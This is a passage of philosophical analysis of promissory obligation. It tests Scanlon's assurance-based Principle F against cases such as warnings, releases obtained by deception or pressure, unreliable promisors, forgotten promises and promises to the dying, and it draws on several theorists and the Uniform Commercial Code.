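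Owens considers two replies. The first is that people would share less useful information if they had to make their statements come true. That may explain why predictions create no duty to perform, but not why announced decisions sometimes do. A man who predicts that he will decide to march presents marching as no less under his control than does a man who says he has already decided, so holding him to it would be no more of a burden. The second reply is that the predictor leaves open whether he will go. If this means he hasn't made up his mind, it only restates the difference that needed explaining. If it means he isn't certain to go, the same is true of people who have decided.

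A prediction can even be more reassuring than a statement of intention. In another of Owens's examples, a woman will enjoy a party only if a certain man stays away, and she asks him to assure her that he will. He tells her that he would love to go, but that his doctor has just vaccinated him and says the side effects will keep him in bed for 48 hours. She is relieved to depend on a medical fact rather than on his fickle intentions. The doctor turns out to be wrong, and the man feels well enough to go. He may have to warn her, but he doesn't have to stay at home. If he had told her instead that he intended to stay away, he might well have had a duty to do so, although she would have had less reason for confidence.

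A defender of Scanlon could say that this case is special because the man presented his absence as out of his hands. In another of Owens's cases, the listener can't tell whether the speaker has any control over the outcome. The speaker believes that her friend Jones has bribed his driving examiner, and assures her that Jones will pass the test without telling her why. If he then discovers that nobody paid the bribe, he ought to warn her, but he needn't offer Jones free driving lessons. Owens does allow that someone who made a prediction on shaky evidence has a duty to make it true if only that can save his listener from serious loss. He attributes this duty to the speaker's earlier carelessness.

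Owens argues by example that F's consent clause doesn't separate promises from predictions. A predictor doesn't usually say that he will act unless the listener lets him off, but he can. In the example, a man's friend wants him at a demonstration against chlorinating the water supply. Her arguments don't convince him, but he finds her hard to defy, so he predicts that he will give in and attend as long as she still wants him to. If an even more imposing supporter of chlorination then wins him over, he violates no duty to his friend by staying away.

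Perhaps she never expected him to hold out against somebody like that. Lewinsohn addresses this possibility with the case of Jonah, whose father fears that he will choose a secular college over a religious one. Jonah tells his father that he prefers the religious college and that a revered rabbi has announced that Jewish law forbids anyone to enrol in a secular college without parental consent. His father can now expect Jonah to stay out of secular college unless his father consents, even if Jonah's preferences change. Later they learn that the rabbi was mistaken. Jonah's preferences change, and he enrols at the secular college. Lewinsohn thinks that Jonah breaks no duty to his father, though he would have if he had promised. If that is right, a listener can have almost the same expectation that a promise produces without having any claim to performance.

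On Scanlon's account, when the promisor openly acknowledges that it would be wrong to let the promisee down, he becomes surer that she will do what she promised, and this strengthens her duty under F. But Owens points out that a promise can also make him less sure. Some people hate to give anyone else a say over what they do. A driver like this might happily announce that she intends to give the lift. But if the passenger insisted on a promise, she might resent it so much that a minor obstacle would keep her at home. If they both know this, the promise lowers his expectation that she will come, but still gives her a duty that the announcement did not.

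These cases don't refute Scanlon's explanation of why a warning can't end a promise, but they suggest that something other than assurance distinguishes promises from equally reassuring statements. Owens thinks it is the promisee's right to decide what the promisor must do. If the promisor could end the promise just by warning the promisee, she would be taking that right back.

### A vacant lot and an escape plan

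Owens takes another case from the legal scholar Charles Fried. A man sells a house and keeps the vacant lot next door. During the negotiations he tells the buyer he intends to build a home for himself on the lot. Several years later he sells the lot to someone who builds a gas station there. Owens imagines that the two men had all the aims and mutual knowledge that F describes. He thinks the seller still need not have wronged the buyer, provided he was sincere and reasonable and made no promise.

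In the Guilty Secret, Harold has a claim to performance although he has done nothing in reliance on the promise. The buyer, by contrast, seems to have no claim that the seller build a home next door, even though he may have bought the house partly because of what he heard and a warning several years later would come too late to help him. If he paid more for the house because of the remark, Principle L might entitle him to some compensation.

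Owens is cautious about how much the case proves. The buyer may insist that a remark like that, in the middle of a house sale, was a commitment. The only clear way to rule this out is for the seller to add that he isn't committing himself, but then he has given Scanlon's early warning and F no longer applies. So the disagreement is about who should bear the consequences when neither party says whether the remark is a commitment. A duty never to sell the lot to a gas station is a heavy burden to impose on the seller for leaving out one sentence. But a buyer about to spend his savings on a house has a strong reason to want to hear that sentence.

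Friedrich and Southwood describe a case with less money at stake. Gazza, a regular at a pub, has interviewed for a job in Wagga Wagga. When Wilko, the barman, asks about it, Gazza sincerely says that he has no desire to live there and won't take the job if offered it. Later he changes his mind. He might owe it to Wilko to tell him so, but he has no duty to turn the job down. Gazza declared an intention rather than making a prediction, so a warning can be enough to meet the speaker's obligation even after the kind of statement that F is supposed to govern.

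Their other case is an objection to Thomson, who thinks a promise is an accepted invitation to rely. Two prisoners on death row can escape only with each other's help. Each invites the other to rely on him, and each accepts. Neither cares about the other's character, because each knows the other has a lot to gain by doing his part. Then, before anyone has relied on the plan, one of them says he won't go through with it. Friedrich and Southwood think this ends his duty to help and that the other prisoner can't insist that he do so. But the other prisoner had already accepted his invitation, so on Thomson's theory the duty should survive.

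A reliance theorist could answer that the duty begins only when somebody relies on the promise. That gives the right result for the prisoners, but Friedrich and Southwood object that it would not be wrong, on this view, to break a promise nobody had yet relied on. Harold's acquaintance, for example, could tell her story without doing wrong if nobody had yet relied on her promise.

The prisoners aren't an ideal test, because a reader may doubt that two condemned men could owe each other a jailbreak, or may suspect that they have made a promise without calling it one. Friedrich and Southwood say the case lacks an invitation to trust. They contrast the prisoners with Albert, who has been unfaithful to his wife, Berta, and promises to be faithful from now on. If he later tells her that he has decided to have another affair, he proves that her trust was misplaced, even if he tells her in time.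 On this view, a warning can't release the promisor from her duty, because it shows that she is abandoning the relationship she invited the promisee to enter. Scanlon can't say this so easily, because his theory requires only that the promisee believe the promisor will perform.

### Taking back a waiver

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states have enacted with some variations, has one rule under which notice does not end a commitment and another under which it usually does. Suppose a mill has contracted to deliver flour to a bakery every Monday, and in March it tells the baker that it won't deliver any in April. The notice doesn't free the mill. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-610*, if losing the deliveries would substantially impair the value of the contract to the baker, she may wait a commercially reasonable time for the mill to perform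 or pursue her remedies for breach, and in either case she may suspend her own performance. According to the official comment, which the D.C. Council prints with its version of the code, this kind of repudiation centres on "an overt communication of intention" or on certain actions, so the mill's warning is what entitles the baker to act before April. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-611* lets the mill withdraw its refusal until its next delivery is due, unless the baker has already cancelled, materially changed her position or indicated that she considers the refusal final.

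The rule for waivers is much closer to what MacCormick and the others on Faggion's list believe about promises. Suppose the baker tells the mill that Wednesday deliveries will do, and so waives her right to have the flour on Mondays. Under subsection 5 of Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-209*, she can retract the waiver for future deliveries once the mill receives reasonable notice that she will require Mondays again. She can't retract it if doing so would be unjust because the mill has materially changed its position in reliance on the waiver. For instance, if the mill has let its Monday driver go, she may have to accept Wednesday deliveries.

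The difference between the two rules doesn't depend on how sure the mill was. In the version the Iowa Legislature publishes, the parties can modify a contract without giving each other anything in return, but they can also agree in advance that only a signed document will change it. If the baker and the mill have done this and then sign a change to Wednesdays, she can't restore Mondays just by giving notice. If they agree to the same change by phone, it can still operate as a waiver, and she can retract it by notice as long as the mill hasn't materially relied on it.

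## Release by the promisee, and how it can be obtained unfairly

A mill that wants to skip its April delivery can also ask the baker, and if she agrees, it owes her no flour that month. Principle F gives every promisee the same power to release the promisor. The promisee is led to expect that the promisor will do what was promised unless the promisee agrees otherwise, and the promisor must do it unless the promisee agrees otherwise.

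The clause in the statement of the duty makes consent the only thing the passenger can do to end that duty. Consenting is different from believing, because he can be certain that she won't come and still not have agreed to it, and he can release her while believing that she would have come. The clause is also part of what he expects, which is why a release doesn't disappoint him as a warning does. He expected a lift unless he agreed to go without one, so if he agrees at five, nothing he expected turns out false.

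### What the passenger expects at noon

Lewinsohn shows that the clause about the passenger's expectation can mean several things. With or without it, the passenger might expect that:

- the driver will come (leaving consent out altogether);
- either she will come or he will consent to her staying away;
- if she were to stay away, he would have consented beforehand;
- even if she no longer has reasons of her own for coming, she will come unless he consents.

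Jacob gave his father a plain assurance that he would not enlist, and Lewinsohn denies that this bound him. The either-or expectation is weaker still. The driver can fulfil it by driving or by getting the passenger to agree to release her, and the expectation doesn't favour either. If she pesters him until he gives in, she fulfils it just as she would by turning up at six.

An expectation about what would have happened if she stayed away is more demanding, but it may depend entirely on how keen she is to come. Lewinsohn imagines Jacob adding that only a plea from his father could make him want to enlist. His father now expects that if Jacob ever enlisted, it would be at his father's request. Jacob has still only described his feelings, and Lewinsohn thinks that when they change, he is as free to enlist as he was before.

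Only the last expectation covers the evening when the driver would rather stay at home. The passenger expects her to come whether or not she wants to, and believes that nobody but the passenger can call it off. Lewinsohn considers this the most charitable reading of F, and Richard Parkhill argued in 2008 that only a promise could satisfy a condition of roughly this kind. Lewinsohn gives the counterexample of Jonah, whose father had this expectation only because of the rabbi's ruling.

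Lewinsohn argues that to exclude Jonah, the passenger would have to expect the driver to come unless he releases her from the very promise she is making. But F would then require only that people keep their promises if the promisee believed them, which hardly explains promising.

A defender of F could say instead that Jacob gave his father less assurance than he seemed to, leading him to expect only that Jacob would stay out unless his reasons changed. Lewinsohn answers with the example of a woman who wants tennis lessons but whose word nobody trusts. She signs an enforceable contract so that the coach will believe he is going to be paid and turn up. The contract reassures him only on the assumption that the law won't change, but she wants him to believe simply that he will be paid. Jacob likewise wanted his father to stop worrying. The defence would also stop promises from binding, because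 a promise reassures people only on the assumption that the promisor will keep it. If every such assumption became a condition, the driver would be obliged only to come unless she broke her word.

### Asking honestly

Suppose the driver rings at five, explains that the trip has become expensive for her, and asks the passenger whether he would mind making his own way home. On the theory in de Kenessey's *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*, she needs his explicit agreement. De Kenessey thinks that a promisor proposes a joint decision about what she will do, which takes effect unless the promisee objects. Either of them can later propose to drop it. If de Kenessey has promised his partner to wash the dishes and she tells him not to bother, he is free at once. If he says he is tired and asks whether the dishes can wait, he is free only if she explicitly agrees. He explains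 that the promisor bears most of the burden of performing and is likely to be too eager to drop the decision, so the promisee's silence shouldn't be enough to release him.

So if the line goes dead before the passenger answers, the driver still has to come. The passenger may also refuse to release her, even for a poor reason. Owens imagines a passenger who is out of shape and would benefit from the walk. A driver who had only said she intended to give him a lift might reasonably change her mind on learning this, but one who has promised must drive him if he insists.

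An honest request for release can leave both of them better off. On the earlier figures, driving costs her $6 and the lift is worth $10 to him. If his colleague can still offer him the slower lift, worth $6, he loses only $4 by releasing her. She saves $5 after her $1 phone call, so she could pay him $4.50 and each of them would gain 50 cents.

This release seems valid, but accounts differ on what could have made it invalid. Owens compared two accounts of invalid promises in his 2007 article *Duress, Deception, and the Validity of a Promise*. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he calls a promise invalid if breaking it would not wrong the promisee. On the "fault account", duress or deception invalidates a promise when the promisee acted wrongly in obtaining it that way. The "injury account" requires that the promisee wronged the promisor by doing so.

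Both accounts can be reversed to cover releases, where the promisor does the persuading. Suppose the driver truthfully tells the passenger that her own sister is ill, breaking a promise to her sister to keep the illness secret, and the passenger releases her. The fault account would make the release invalid because she acted wrongly in obtaining it. The injury account more plausibly implies that she may stay at home, because she wronged her sister and the passenger has no complaint.

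### A false breakdown

Now suppose she tells him that her car has broken down when it is running fine. If he says "never mind", he may just be being polite because he thinks she can't give him a lift, without releasing her from her promise. Even if she then asks him to release her and he agrees, he is excusing her in the false belief that she can't come.

De Kenessey's explanation of why deception invalidates promises extends to this case. In an example he takes from Thomson, Cora promises Diego $1,000 for a Van Gogh that Diego knows is a forgery. If Diego were really deciding with her what she should do, he would tell her that her reason for paying him is false. He keeps quiet, so he is only pretending to deliberate with her, and they make no joint decision. People cancel a joint decision the same way they make one, so the lying driver hasn't cancelled hers, and her promise stands.

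In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum discuss people who deceive others into sex. They separate what a person must understand to consent from what the other party must disclose, and argue that deceptive disclosure invalidates consent. The passenger understands that he is agreeing to go home without a lift, so the problem is what the driver told him.

He might be just as mistaken even if she hasn't deceived him. Suppose a warning light convinces her that the car won't make the journey, she tells him so, and he releases her from the promise. She has obtained this release fairly. But if a mechanic tells her at half past five that nothing is wrong, and she doesn't tell the passenger, she is taking advantage of a decision she knows he would want to reconsider.

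The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered a deception of this general kind in 1891, in a woman's suit against a man for breaking his promise to marry her. When the case was ready for trial, he brought her a formal release, and she signed it. She alleged that she did so because he had lied to her. The court observed that the release would have ended her suit if he had obtained it without fraud. Her release covered damages for a breach that had already happened, while the passenger's covers the performance itself. Still, it would be odd if a lie invalidated one release but not the other.

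### A refusal that would be embarrassing

The driver may tell no lies but make it unpleasant for him to refuse. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, treats consent as a way of releasing people from duties they owe, and says that his argument applies to duties to act as well as duties to refrain. He compares two threats a customer might use to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. The customer might threaten to stop coming or to spread false rumours, either of which would cost the club $1,000. The owner gives in just as voluntarily in both cases, yet Dougherty judges the consent valid only when the customer threatened to stay away.

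He explains this by what he calls the Complaint Principle. Consent is normally invalid if it is given because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, and the person consenting has a legitimate complaint about how this affected his incentives. If a driver says she will offer no more lifts if her passenger insists on this one, she is threatening only to withdraw a favour, so his release is probably valid. His release is not valid if she instead threatens to tell the office about his drinking.

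Embarrassment is harder to classify. A shy man finds any request difficult to refuse, and she doesn't wrong him just by asking for release. But suppose she asks in front of his manager and six colleagues, just after telling them how exhausted she is. He says it's fine because he would look selfish if he refused. She has chosen a setting that makes refusing harder, and he can fairly object that she should have asked him in private. If so, the Complaint Principle counts against this release.

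The driver does not have to intend the pressure, either. In another of Dougherty's cases, a man knows that he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her. He warns her out of concern for her, but her consent is still invalid. A passenger's release may likewise be invalid when the driver truthfully warns him that she will shout at him all the way home if he insists.

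Sometimes the pressure comes from a third person. Suppose the driver's brother will smash the passenger's glasses if she gives him the lift, and she can't stop him. The passenger sincerely asks her to stay at home. Dougherty's verdict on a similar case suggests that this release is valid, because it expresses how the passenger wants her to act in the circumstances. Suppose instead that the brother only wants to hear the passenger say that he releases her, and doesn't care whether she drives. The passenger says it to save his glasses, but still hopes she will come. If the driver knows this, she should give him the lift.

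In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Darwall makes a related demand about accepting a promise. He says that a promisee can insist on being free to reject it, so nobody may force, manipulate or deceive him into accepting. If he needs this protection when a promisor offers him a right, he presumably needs it at least as much when the promisor wants him to give that right up. New York law also covers more than outright lies and threats. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) describes a ruling that allowed a lawsuit to continue despite a signed release, because of allegations that the release resulted from "overreaching or unfair circumstances".

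### Lowering his hopes

The driver could also spend the afternoon gradually lowering his expectation of a lift. At two she mentions the forecast, at three a noise in the engine, and at four how badly she slept. She never says that she isn't coming, but by five he puts his chance of a lift at 0.1.

The passenger expects to lose the lift, but he has not consented to losing it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, sets out the two main views of what consent requires. On one, a person consents by forming a certain mental state, such as mentally waiving a claim. On the other, he must also communicate this, or at least try to. The passenger has done neither, because expecting a loss is not the same as waiving a claim.

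Suppose the promisee does privately decide to let her off, and she stays at home without knowing it. Renzo holds that consent can be defective when the person who benefits from it isn't sensitive to the other's state of mind. On this view, the promisee's consent still releases her, but she owes him something, perhaps an apology or an explanation. Renzo also questions whether people release each other from promises in the same way as they consent to lend a car, so his view can't settle the case of the lift.

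Her work that afternoon helps her if she then asks, "Shall we just forget about it?" At noon his trust was 0.9, so agreeing would have meant giving up a lift worth $9 to him on average. Now he thinks he would be giving up only $1, so a very slight reason may persuade him.

Whether this release is valid depends on how she lowered his hopes. If the engine really might fail, she has given him accurate news and he can make an informed choice. If she picked out alarming details about a car she knew to be sound, she has deceived him as the breakdown story would have, only more gradually. If she truthfully conveyed that she probably wouldn't bother to come, she has led him to choose as if the lift were already lost, when he was entitled to choose between having it and letting her off. De Kenessey objects to something similar, though far worse, in Thomson's example of a gunman who makes his victim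 promise him $1,000. The victim chooses between paying and being shot, when the gunman had no right to make shooting her one of the possibilities.

If the passenger accepts his colleague's lift because he no longer trusts the driver, that doesn't necessarily release her from her promise either. He can make other arrangements without excusing her, just as the baker could suspend her own side of the contract without excusing the mill.

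### Theories that leave expectations out

The same problem arises even if promises don't bind through expectations. De Kenessey bases the duty on a joint decision, and the authority theorist Owens bases it on the promisee's right to decide, but under both theories the driver benefits if the passenger releases her. De Kenessey acknowledges this in his remark about overeager promisors. Because he requires explicit agreement, the driver can't treat silence as a yes, but she can still try to talk the passenger into saying yes.

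The theories do differ in which methods they reward. This is how the cases come out if the duty simply follows the passenger's belief at six, and if only a valid release can end it:

| What happens before six | Duty follows his belief at six | Only a valid release ends the duty |
|---|---|---|
| He hears honest news and lets her off | Free | Free |
| He hears honest news, insists, and still expects her | Bound | Bound |
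| He believes the false breakdown story | Free | Bound |
| He lets her off to avoid looking selfish in public | Free | Probably bound |
| His trust falls to 0.1 and she asks him nothing | Almost free | Bound |

Suppose the driver always does her duty, and that only a valid release can end it. An honest request costs her $1 and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails she has to drive, which costs $6, so her average cost is 1 + 6(1 − *p*) dollars. This is less than $6 whenever *p* is above 1/6, so she has good reason to ask, and to ask persuasively. The breakdown story might raise the chance that he agrees almost to 1, but the release would be invalid, so she would still have to drive and would have spent $7 in total. If the duty followed his belief, the same story would save her $5.

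This protection is only as reliable as her own judgment of whether she pressed him too hard, and if she lies, he may never find out.

If nobody could release the driver from her promise, she would have no reason to try to get the passenger to release her. Owens considers a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise never to sell him cigarettes again, whatever the smoker says later. The law doesn't generally enforce such promises, and Owens thinks most people would find it hard to say whether the tobacconist wrongs the smoker by giving in. A passenger who knew he was easily embarrassed might ask the driver for such a promise at noon. She would then gain nothing by asking him in front of his manager to release her, but he couldn't release her if somebody offered him a faster lift.

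## Promisees who expect nothing: the unreliable friend, the forgotten promise and the deathbed

A driver who doesn't want her passenger to count on her may not need to do anything if she has already let him down often enough. Scanlon described a similarly unreliable person, the Profligate Pal, who has borrowed money from a friend several times, promising each time to repay it, and has never done so. Now he begs for another loan and makes the same promise. The friend gives him the money without expecting it back, and nothing he could say would change her mind.

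Principle F applies only if the promisor leads the promisee to expect performance and has good reason to believe he has assured her. The Pal has done neither, so F gives him no duty to repay her, even if he wins the lottery next week. If he had repaid all the earlier loans, she would have believed him, and F would require him to repay this one too.

### The friend who never repays

Scanlon replies, in a passage Encarnacion quotes, that this is one of several "impure cases" and not a central case of promising. He thinks the Pal may owe "a debt of gratitude", but that what the Pal received was "a gift, tactfully described as a loan".

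People sometimes call a gift a loan to spare somebody's pride. But Encarnacion objects that the friend can't turn a loan into a gift just by thinking of it as one, any more than a taxpayer can turn his taxes into a gift that way. She may plan never to ask for the money, or to forgive the debt if the Pal mentions it, but he still owes it until she carries out that plan.

The loan is an imperfect test, because the Pal has his friend's money and might have to return it even if he had promised nothing. Encarnacion therefore describes a plumber, the only licensed one in a small town, who is always late. A customer makes him promise to come at exactly noon. She doesn't believe him, and he turns up very late. Scanlon could say that any plumber owes his customers punctuality. So Encarnacion imagines that the plumber instead says he will try his hardest but can't promise, because he has had trouble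 keeping promises. The customer expects just as little of him, he has the same professional duties, and he is just as late. Yet he seems to have done less wrong than when he promised.

A defender of Scanlon might say that the second plumber is merely more honest. But Principle D, the duty of care, can't easily explain why it was wrong for the first plumber to be late, because the principle concerns false expectations and his customer never formed one.

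Encarnacion's hardest case for Scanlon is a pessimist who, because of a psychological quirk, can't believe anyone will keep a promise. He accepts promises anyway, and is astonished whenever somebody keeps one. The people who make him promises may be strangers who owe him neither gratitude nor professional care. Under F, none of them could bind themselves to him, so he could never demand that they perform or compensate him. Encarnacion doubts the possible reply that promising, like friendship, requires trust and so isn't open to a man who trusts nobody. The pessimist seems to have an especially good reason to want a claim on other people, since he can't take comfort in expecting them to act well.

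### A bad name as an asset

Encarnacion objects that F rewards bad behaviour, because under F a person's duty to keep promises weakens if he has broken many of them. A liar's duty not to tell harmful lies doesn't weaken in this way. Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, makes the same objection, quoting Berislav Marušić's observation that on expectation theories a promise that raises no expectation isn't binding. Seana Shiffrin thinks that even many opponents of practice theories are wrong to require the promisee to believe that the promisor will perform.

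Under F, a false reputation for unreliability can also prevent a promissory duty from arising. Suppose the plumber retires and his punctual son takes over the business, but malicious rumours convince the town that the son is even worse than his father. A customer asks him to promise to come at noon, and he does, but the customer doesn't believe him. He arrives on time, though under F he had no promissory duty to do so. F does bind a plausible swindler whom nobody in town knows, because his victims believe him.

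A reputation for breaking promises drives away people who can deal with somebody else. Encarnacion points out that, under F, it can also make it harder for a person who wants to reform to do so. Suppose the Pal has a 40 per cent chance of doing something useful for his friend if he merely intends to do it, but a 51 per cent chance if he can give her the right to demand it of him. Under F he can't give her that right, so his chance stays at 40 per cent.

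These drawbacks may deter most people from setting out to be unreliable. But they affect the Pal's future dealings and don't help the friend who has just lent him money. They also matter less to someone who makes many promises, some much harder to keep than others. A driver who foresaw that one lift in the spring would be very burdensome could break a few easy promises over the winter to lower her passenger's expectations. If he noticed the pattern, he would offer her nothing in return for her promises, but he might just think she was careless.

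### Doubt that feeds on itself

Most promisees, unlike the Pal's friend, are confident that the promisor will do her duty, but under F that duty depends on their confidence. Van Roojen quotes Kolodny and Wallace's argument that, because of this circle, the promisee must get his assurance "by some other means" before F can give him any.

This circle gives a reluctant promisor two ways to remove her duty. The driver can make the passenger doubt that she will come, which removes the expectation that F requires. She can also make him doubt that she has a duty, and so remove his reason for expecting her. A remark like "you know what I'm like" may raise both doubts.

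Van Roojen thinks the circle is harmless, and compares it to the way people coordinate when they can't communicate. Before mobile phones were common, he and his companion Jennifer were driving separately from Illinois to Nebraska and lost each other on the road. Each stopped and telephoned his parents, whose house they had left that morning, about five minutes apart. Calling made sense for each of them only if the other would call too. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had no way to agree on a place, and most chose Grand Central Station. In both cases, people reasonably formed an expectation that was justified only if somebody else formed a matching one.

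On van Roojen's account, the driver and the passenger have a common goal of this kind, because he wants assurance and she wants to give it. She can start by honestly telling him that she intends to come and isn't likely to reconsider, which gives him a weak reason to expect her. F then gives her some reason to come, which gives him a stronger reason to expect her, and so on. They don't have to take these steps one at a time, because both can foresee the result.

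Encarnacion defends the weak reason with an example. Phil tells Gustavo he intends to go to the symphony, knowing that Gustavo will spend money on going too. He doesn't mention that any passing whim could change his mind, and on the night of the concert he stays home to watch cartoons. Encarnacion thinks Phil violated Principle D by leaving this out. If so, a listener who knows that a speaker takes D seriously can infer that the speaker's intention is reasonably firm.

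Both defences assume that the promisee already thinks the promisor is honest, or at least careful. They answer Kolodny and Wallace's charge that no promise could get started under F, but they don't cover the case of the Pal's friend, who doesn't take the Pal's stated intentions seriously. The comparison with coordination also suggests that doubt can be as stable as confidence. If Jennifer and van Roojen had each thought that the other wouldn't ring van Roojen's parents, neither would have had a reason to ring them.

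Van Roojen argues that F should cover expectations short of full belief, such as those of a passenger who only half believes the driver. He suggests that the promisor's reason to perform may vary with the strength of the grounds she gave for expecting performance. A driver with a patchy record would then still have some duty, but a weaker one than a reliable driver who said the same words.

### Making the duty depend on the attempt

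Encarnacion (2014), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, argued that Scanlon's theory wrongly denies some people the ability to make binding promises, and proposed a modified version. In his dissertation he calls the new principle F\*. The promisor must aim to assure the promisee, intend him to know this, and have good reason to think that he does know it. She must then perform even if he doesn't believe her, unless he consents otherwise or she has special justification. F\* therefore binds the Pal, both plumbers and anyone who makes a promise to the pessimist. It also binds people who promise insincerely, since they aim to assure the promisee even though they don't intend to perform.

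Encarnacion still thinks that promises are valuable mainly because they provide assurance. He compares them to knives, which are valuable because they cut, although a blunt knife is still a knife. But F\* is harder to defend than F on Scanlon's own terms. Scanlon justified the burden on the promisor by the value of the assurance she provides, and the pessimist gets no assurance. To explain what the pessimist would lose under F, Encarnacion appeals to the right to hold people to account. If that right is valuable enough to justify the duty, it is not obvious why the promisor should have to try to assure anyone.

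This matters for someone as unreliable as the Pal, because people don't usually try to do what they know they can't. Suppose he says, "I promise, for whatever that's worth," knowing that it won't convince her. He may not be trying to convince her, in which case F\* doesn't bind him. So a bad enough reputation might still free him, if he knew how bad it was.

Friedrich and Southwood discuss Albert, who has had an affair and promises his wife, Berta, that he will be faithful. In one version, Berta replies that she knows he is sincere but isn't convinced he won't do it again, and that she will give him one last chance. If he then has another affair, he can hardly defend himself by saying that she never believed him. Friedrich and Southwood say that he invited her trust and she accepted the invitation, which is enough to bind him.

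They offer two explanations of how she could accept an invitation to trust him while doubting that he will be faithful. Trust might be a feeling or attitude rather than a belief, so she can trust him and still have doubts. Or she might accept by giving him the chance to earn trust she doesn't yet have.

Scanlon could call this another impure case, since Albert presumably had a duty to be faithful long before this promise. But if he has an affair after Berta has given him a last chance, he seems to wrong her in a further way, just as the plumber's lateness seems worse when he has promised to be punctual.

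If Berta says instead that she will never trust him again, she has rejected his invitation, and on this theory his promise doesn't bind him. At least that depends on her decision, and not merely on what she believes. The Pal is a more awkward case, because Friedrich and Southwood say that nobody can issue a genuine invitation that they know has no chance of being accepted. Their example is a wedding invitation to a great-great-grandmother who can't leave her hospital bed, which is really a way of making her feel included. If the Pal knows that his friend will never trust him, his promise may not be a genuine invitation either.

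Liberman's own theory leaves less room for this excuse. She argues that a promise expresses a resolution, an intention especially resistant to second thoughts, and that expressing a resolution subjects the speaker to the norms on resolutions whether or not he has formed one. The promisee must accept the promise, but she needn't believe that he will keep it. An unreliable friend who promises to repay a loan conveys that he has resolved to repay it, even if the lender doubts that he will carry out his resolution. It is difficult to explain why expressing a resolution should create a duty to the promisee, when somebody who merely announces that he has resolved to run a marathon doesn't owe it to his audience to run. Liberman answers that the promisor's resolution is conditional on the promisee's acceptance.

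Another way to keep assurance in the theory is to change what the promisee is sure of. *Promising by Normative Assurance* (2023) argues that a promisor assures the promisee that the normative situation is a certain way, not that the promisor will do something. On a theory like this, the Pal's friend could be sure both that he owes her the money and that she will never get it.

### When the promisee forgets

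The passenger may fully believe the driver's promise at noon but forget it by six. If her duty depends on what he believes at six, she no longer has to keep the promise, whether he forgot because of a head injury or because she drugged him.

Drugging a colleague is wrong whatever he forgets as a result, so the wrongness of the drugging does not show that the promise survives. The promisor might owe him an apology, medical help and a lift home simply because she drugged him. A better test of whether the promise still binds her is a case in which he forgets it by accident.

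The lift is also an awkward example, since any decent colleague would help an injured man get home anyway. Harold's secret is a clearer example. Suppose his acquaintance promises on Monday not to tell the embarrassing story, and on Wednesday he falls off a ladder and forgets that they discussed it. He no longer expects her to keep quiet, because he doesn't remember that she knows the story. If she tells it at dinner on Saturday, she still seems to break her promise, and if his memory came back on Sunday, he could reasonably hold it against her.

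Scanlon can explain this in the same way he can explain why a warning doesn't release her. If promises lapsed when the promisee forgot them, Harold could be sure on Monday only that she would keep quiet for as long as he remembered the promise. The argument is weaker here because someone who knows that a warning could end the promise has good reason to worry about it all week, but hardly anybody worries that he will fall off a ladder and forget what he was told.

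For some promises, however, the promisee expects to forget. A man asks his sister to promise to remind him in May to renew his passport, so that he can stop thinking about it. If her duty ended when he forgot, it would end just when he needed her to act. A reliance theorist can say that he relied on her by not writing it down. But this case is a problem for a theory based on felt disappointment. When he reaches the airport with an expired passport, he will be upset about missing his flight, but he won't be disappointed in his sister if he doesn't remember her promise.

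Forgetting does sometimes change what the promisor should do. By six the passenger may have agreed to dinner near the office and no longer want a lift. He can't release the driver from a promise he doesn't remember, so she should remind him and ask whether he still wants the lift. But a driver who cares only about his expectations has a reason not to remind him, because he expects nothing from her now and a reminder would bring back both his expectation and her duty.

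If the original duty survives, erasing the passenger's memory makes him unlikely to complain when she stays at home, but it doesn't free her from that duty.

### Promises to the dead

Death removes that risk altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mid-twentieth-century objection to act utilitarianism in which someone makes a promise to a companion on a desert island, and the companion then dies. Suppose the dying man asks that his savings go to his racing club, and the survivor promises to see to it. After his rescue, the survivor learns that a hospital would do far more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it won't disappoint anyone or damage anyone's trust in promises. If only the consequences of this one act matter, he should apparently give the money to the hospital, but many people think that would wrong the dead man.

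In Friedrich and Southwood's example, Frank is dying and has long wished that his wife Emily would make peace with their estranged daughter, Gabriela. Emily has refused for forty years. Now she takes his hand, tells him that she is going to sort things out with Gabriela, and asks him to trust her. Visibly relieved, he thanks her and dies. If she then never tries to reconcile with Gabriela, she seems to wrong him. But she can't have invited him to rely on her, since they both knew that he would make no further plans. She also didn't give him the authority to decide whether she must do it, since he wouldn't be there to decide. Liberman likewise objects to authority theories on the ground that nobody holds the transferred authority once the promisee is dead.

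Principle F accounts for Emily's case better than the Pal's. Frank wanted assurance and Emily gave it to him, and F does not require him to stay alive. F also explains his relief. If her duty ended when he died, her promise would have given him very little reason to think she would keep it afterwards.

But F may now be too strict, because the dead can't consent to anything. Suppose Gabriela writes to say that a visit would only upset her. Frank might well have told Emily not to go, and van Roojen suggests that F may need an extra clause for cases in which we know that someone dead or absent would release us. Emily would then have to judge what Frank would have said, and after avoiding her daughter for forty years, she might be tempted to conclude that he would have released her.

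Encarnacion is less certain that every deathbed promise binds. He discusses a son who promises his dying mother that he will look after the family, although he can't afford to. Encarnacion is comfortable saying that the son has bound himself, but for anyone who disagrees, he suggests that the promisee's death might count as a special justification for not performing. If so, Frank's death would also release Emily, when he could no longer object.

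### Promisees who cannot form expectations

Nick Leonard, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, extends the objection to small children and people with severe cognitive limitations. They can't form the expectations these theories require or rely on a promise, but he thinks people who make them promises still owe it to them to keep those promises. Encarnacion's F\* would not obviously help, because it still requires the promisee to understand that the promisor is trying to assure him.

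Friedrich and Southwood conclude the opposite, that nobody can make a promise to an infant, and they count it as a strength of their theory that it explains why. The disagreement is partly about which duties come from promises. On either view, a father wrongs his baby daughter if he promises her a good education and then gambles the money away. Friedrich and Southwood can say that he owed her the education as her father, while Leonard thinks the promise matters too.

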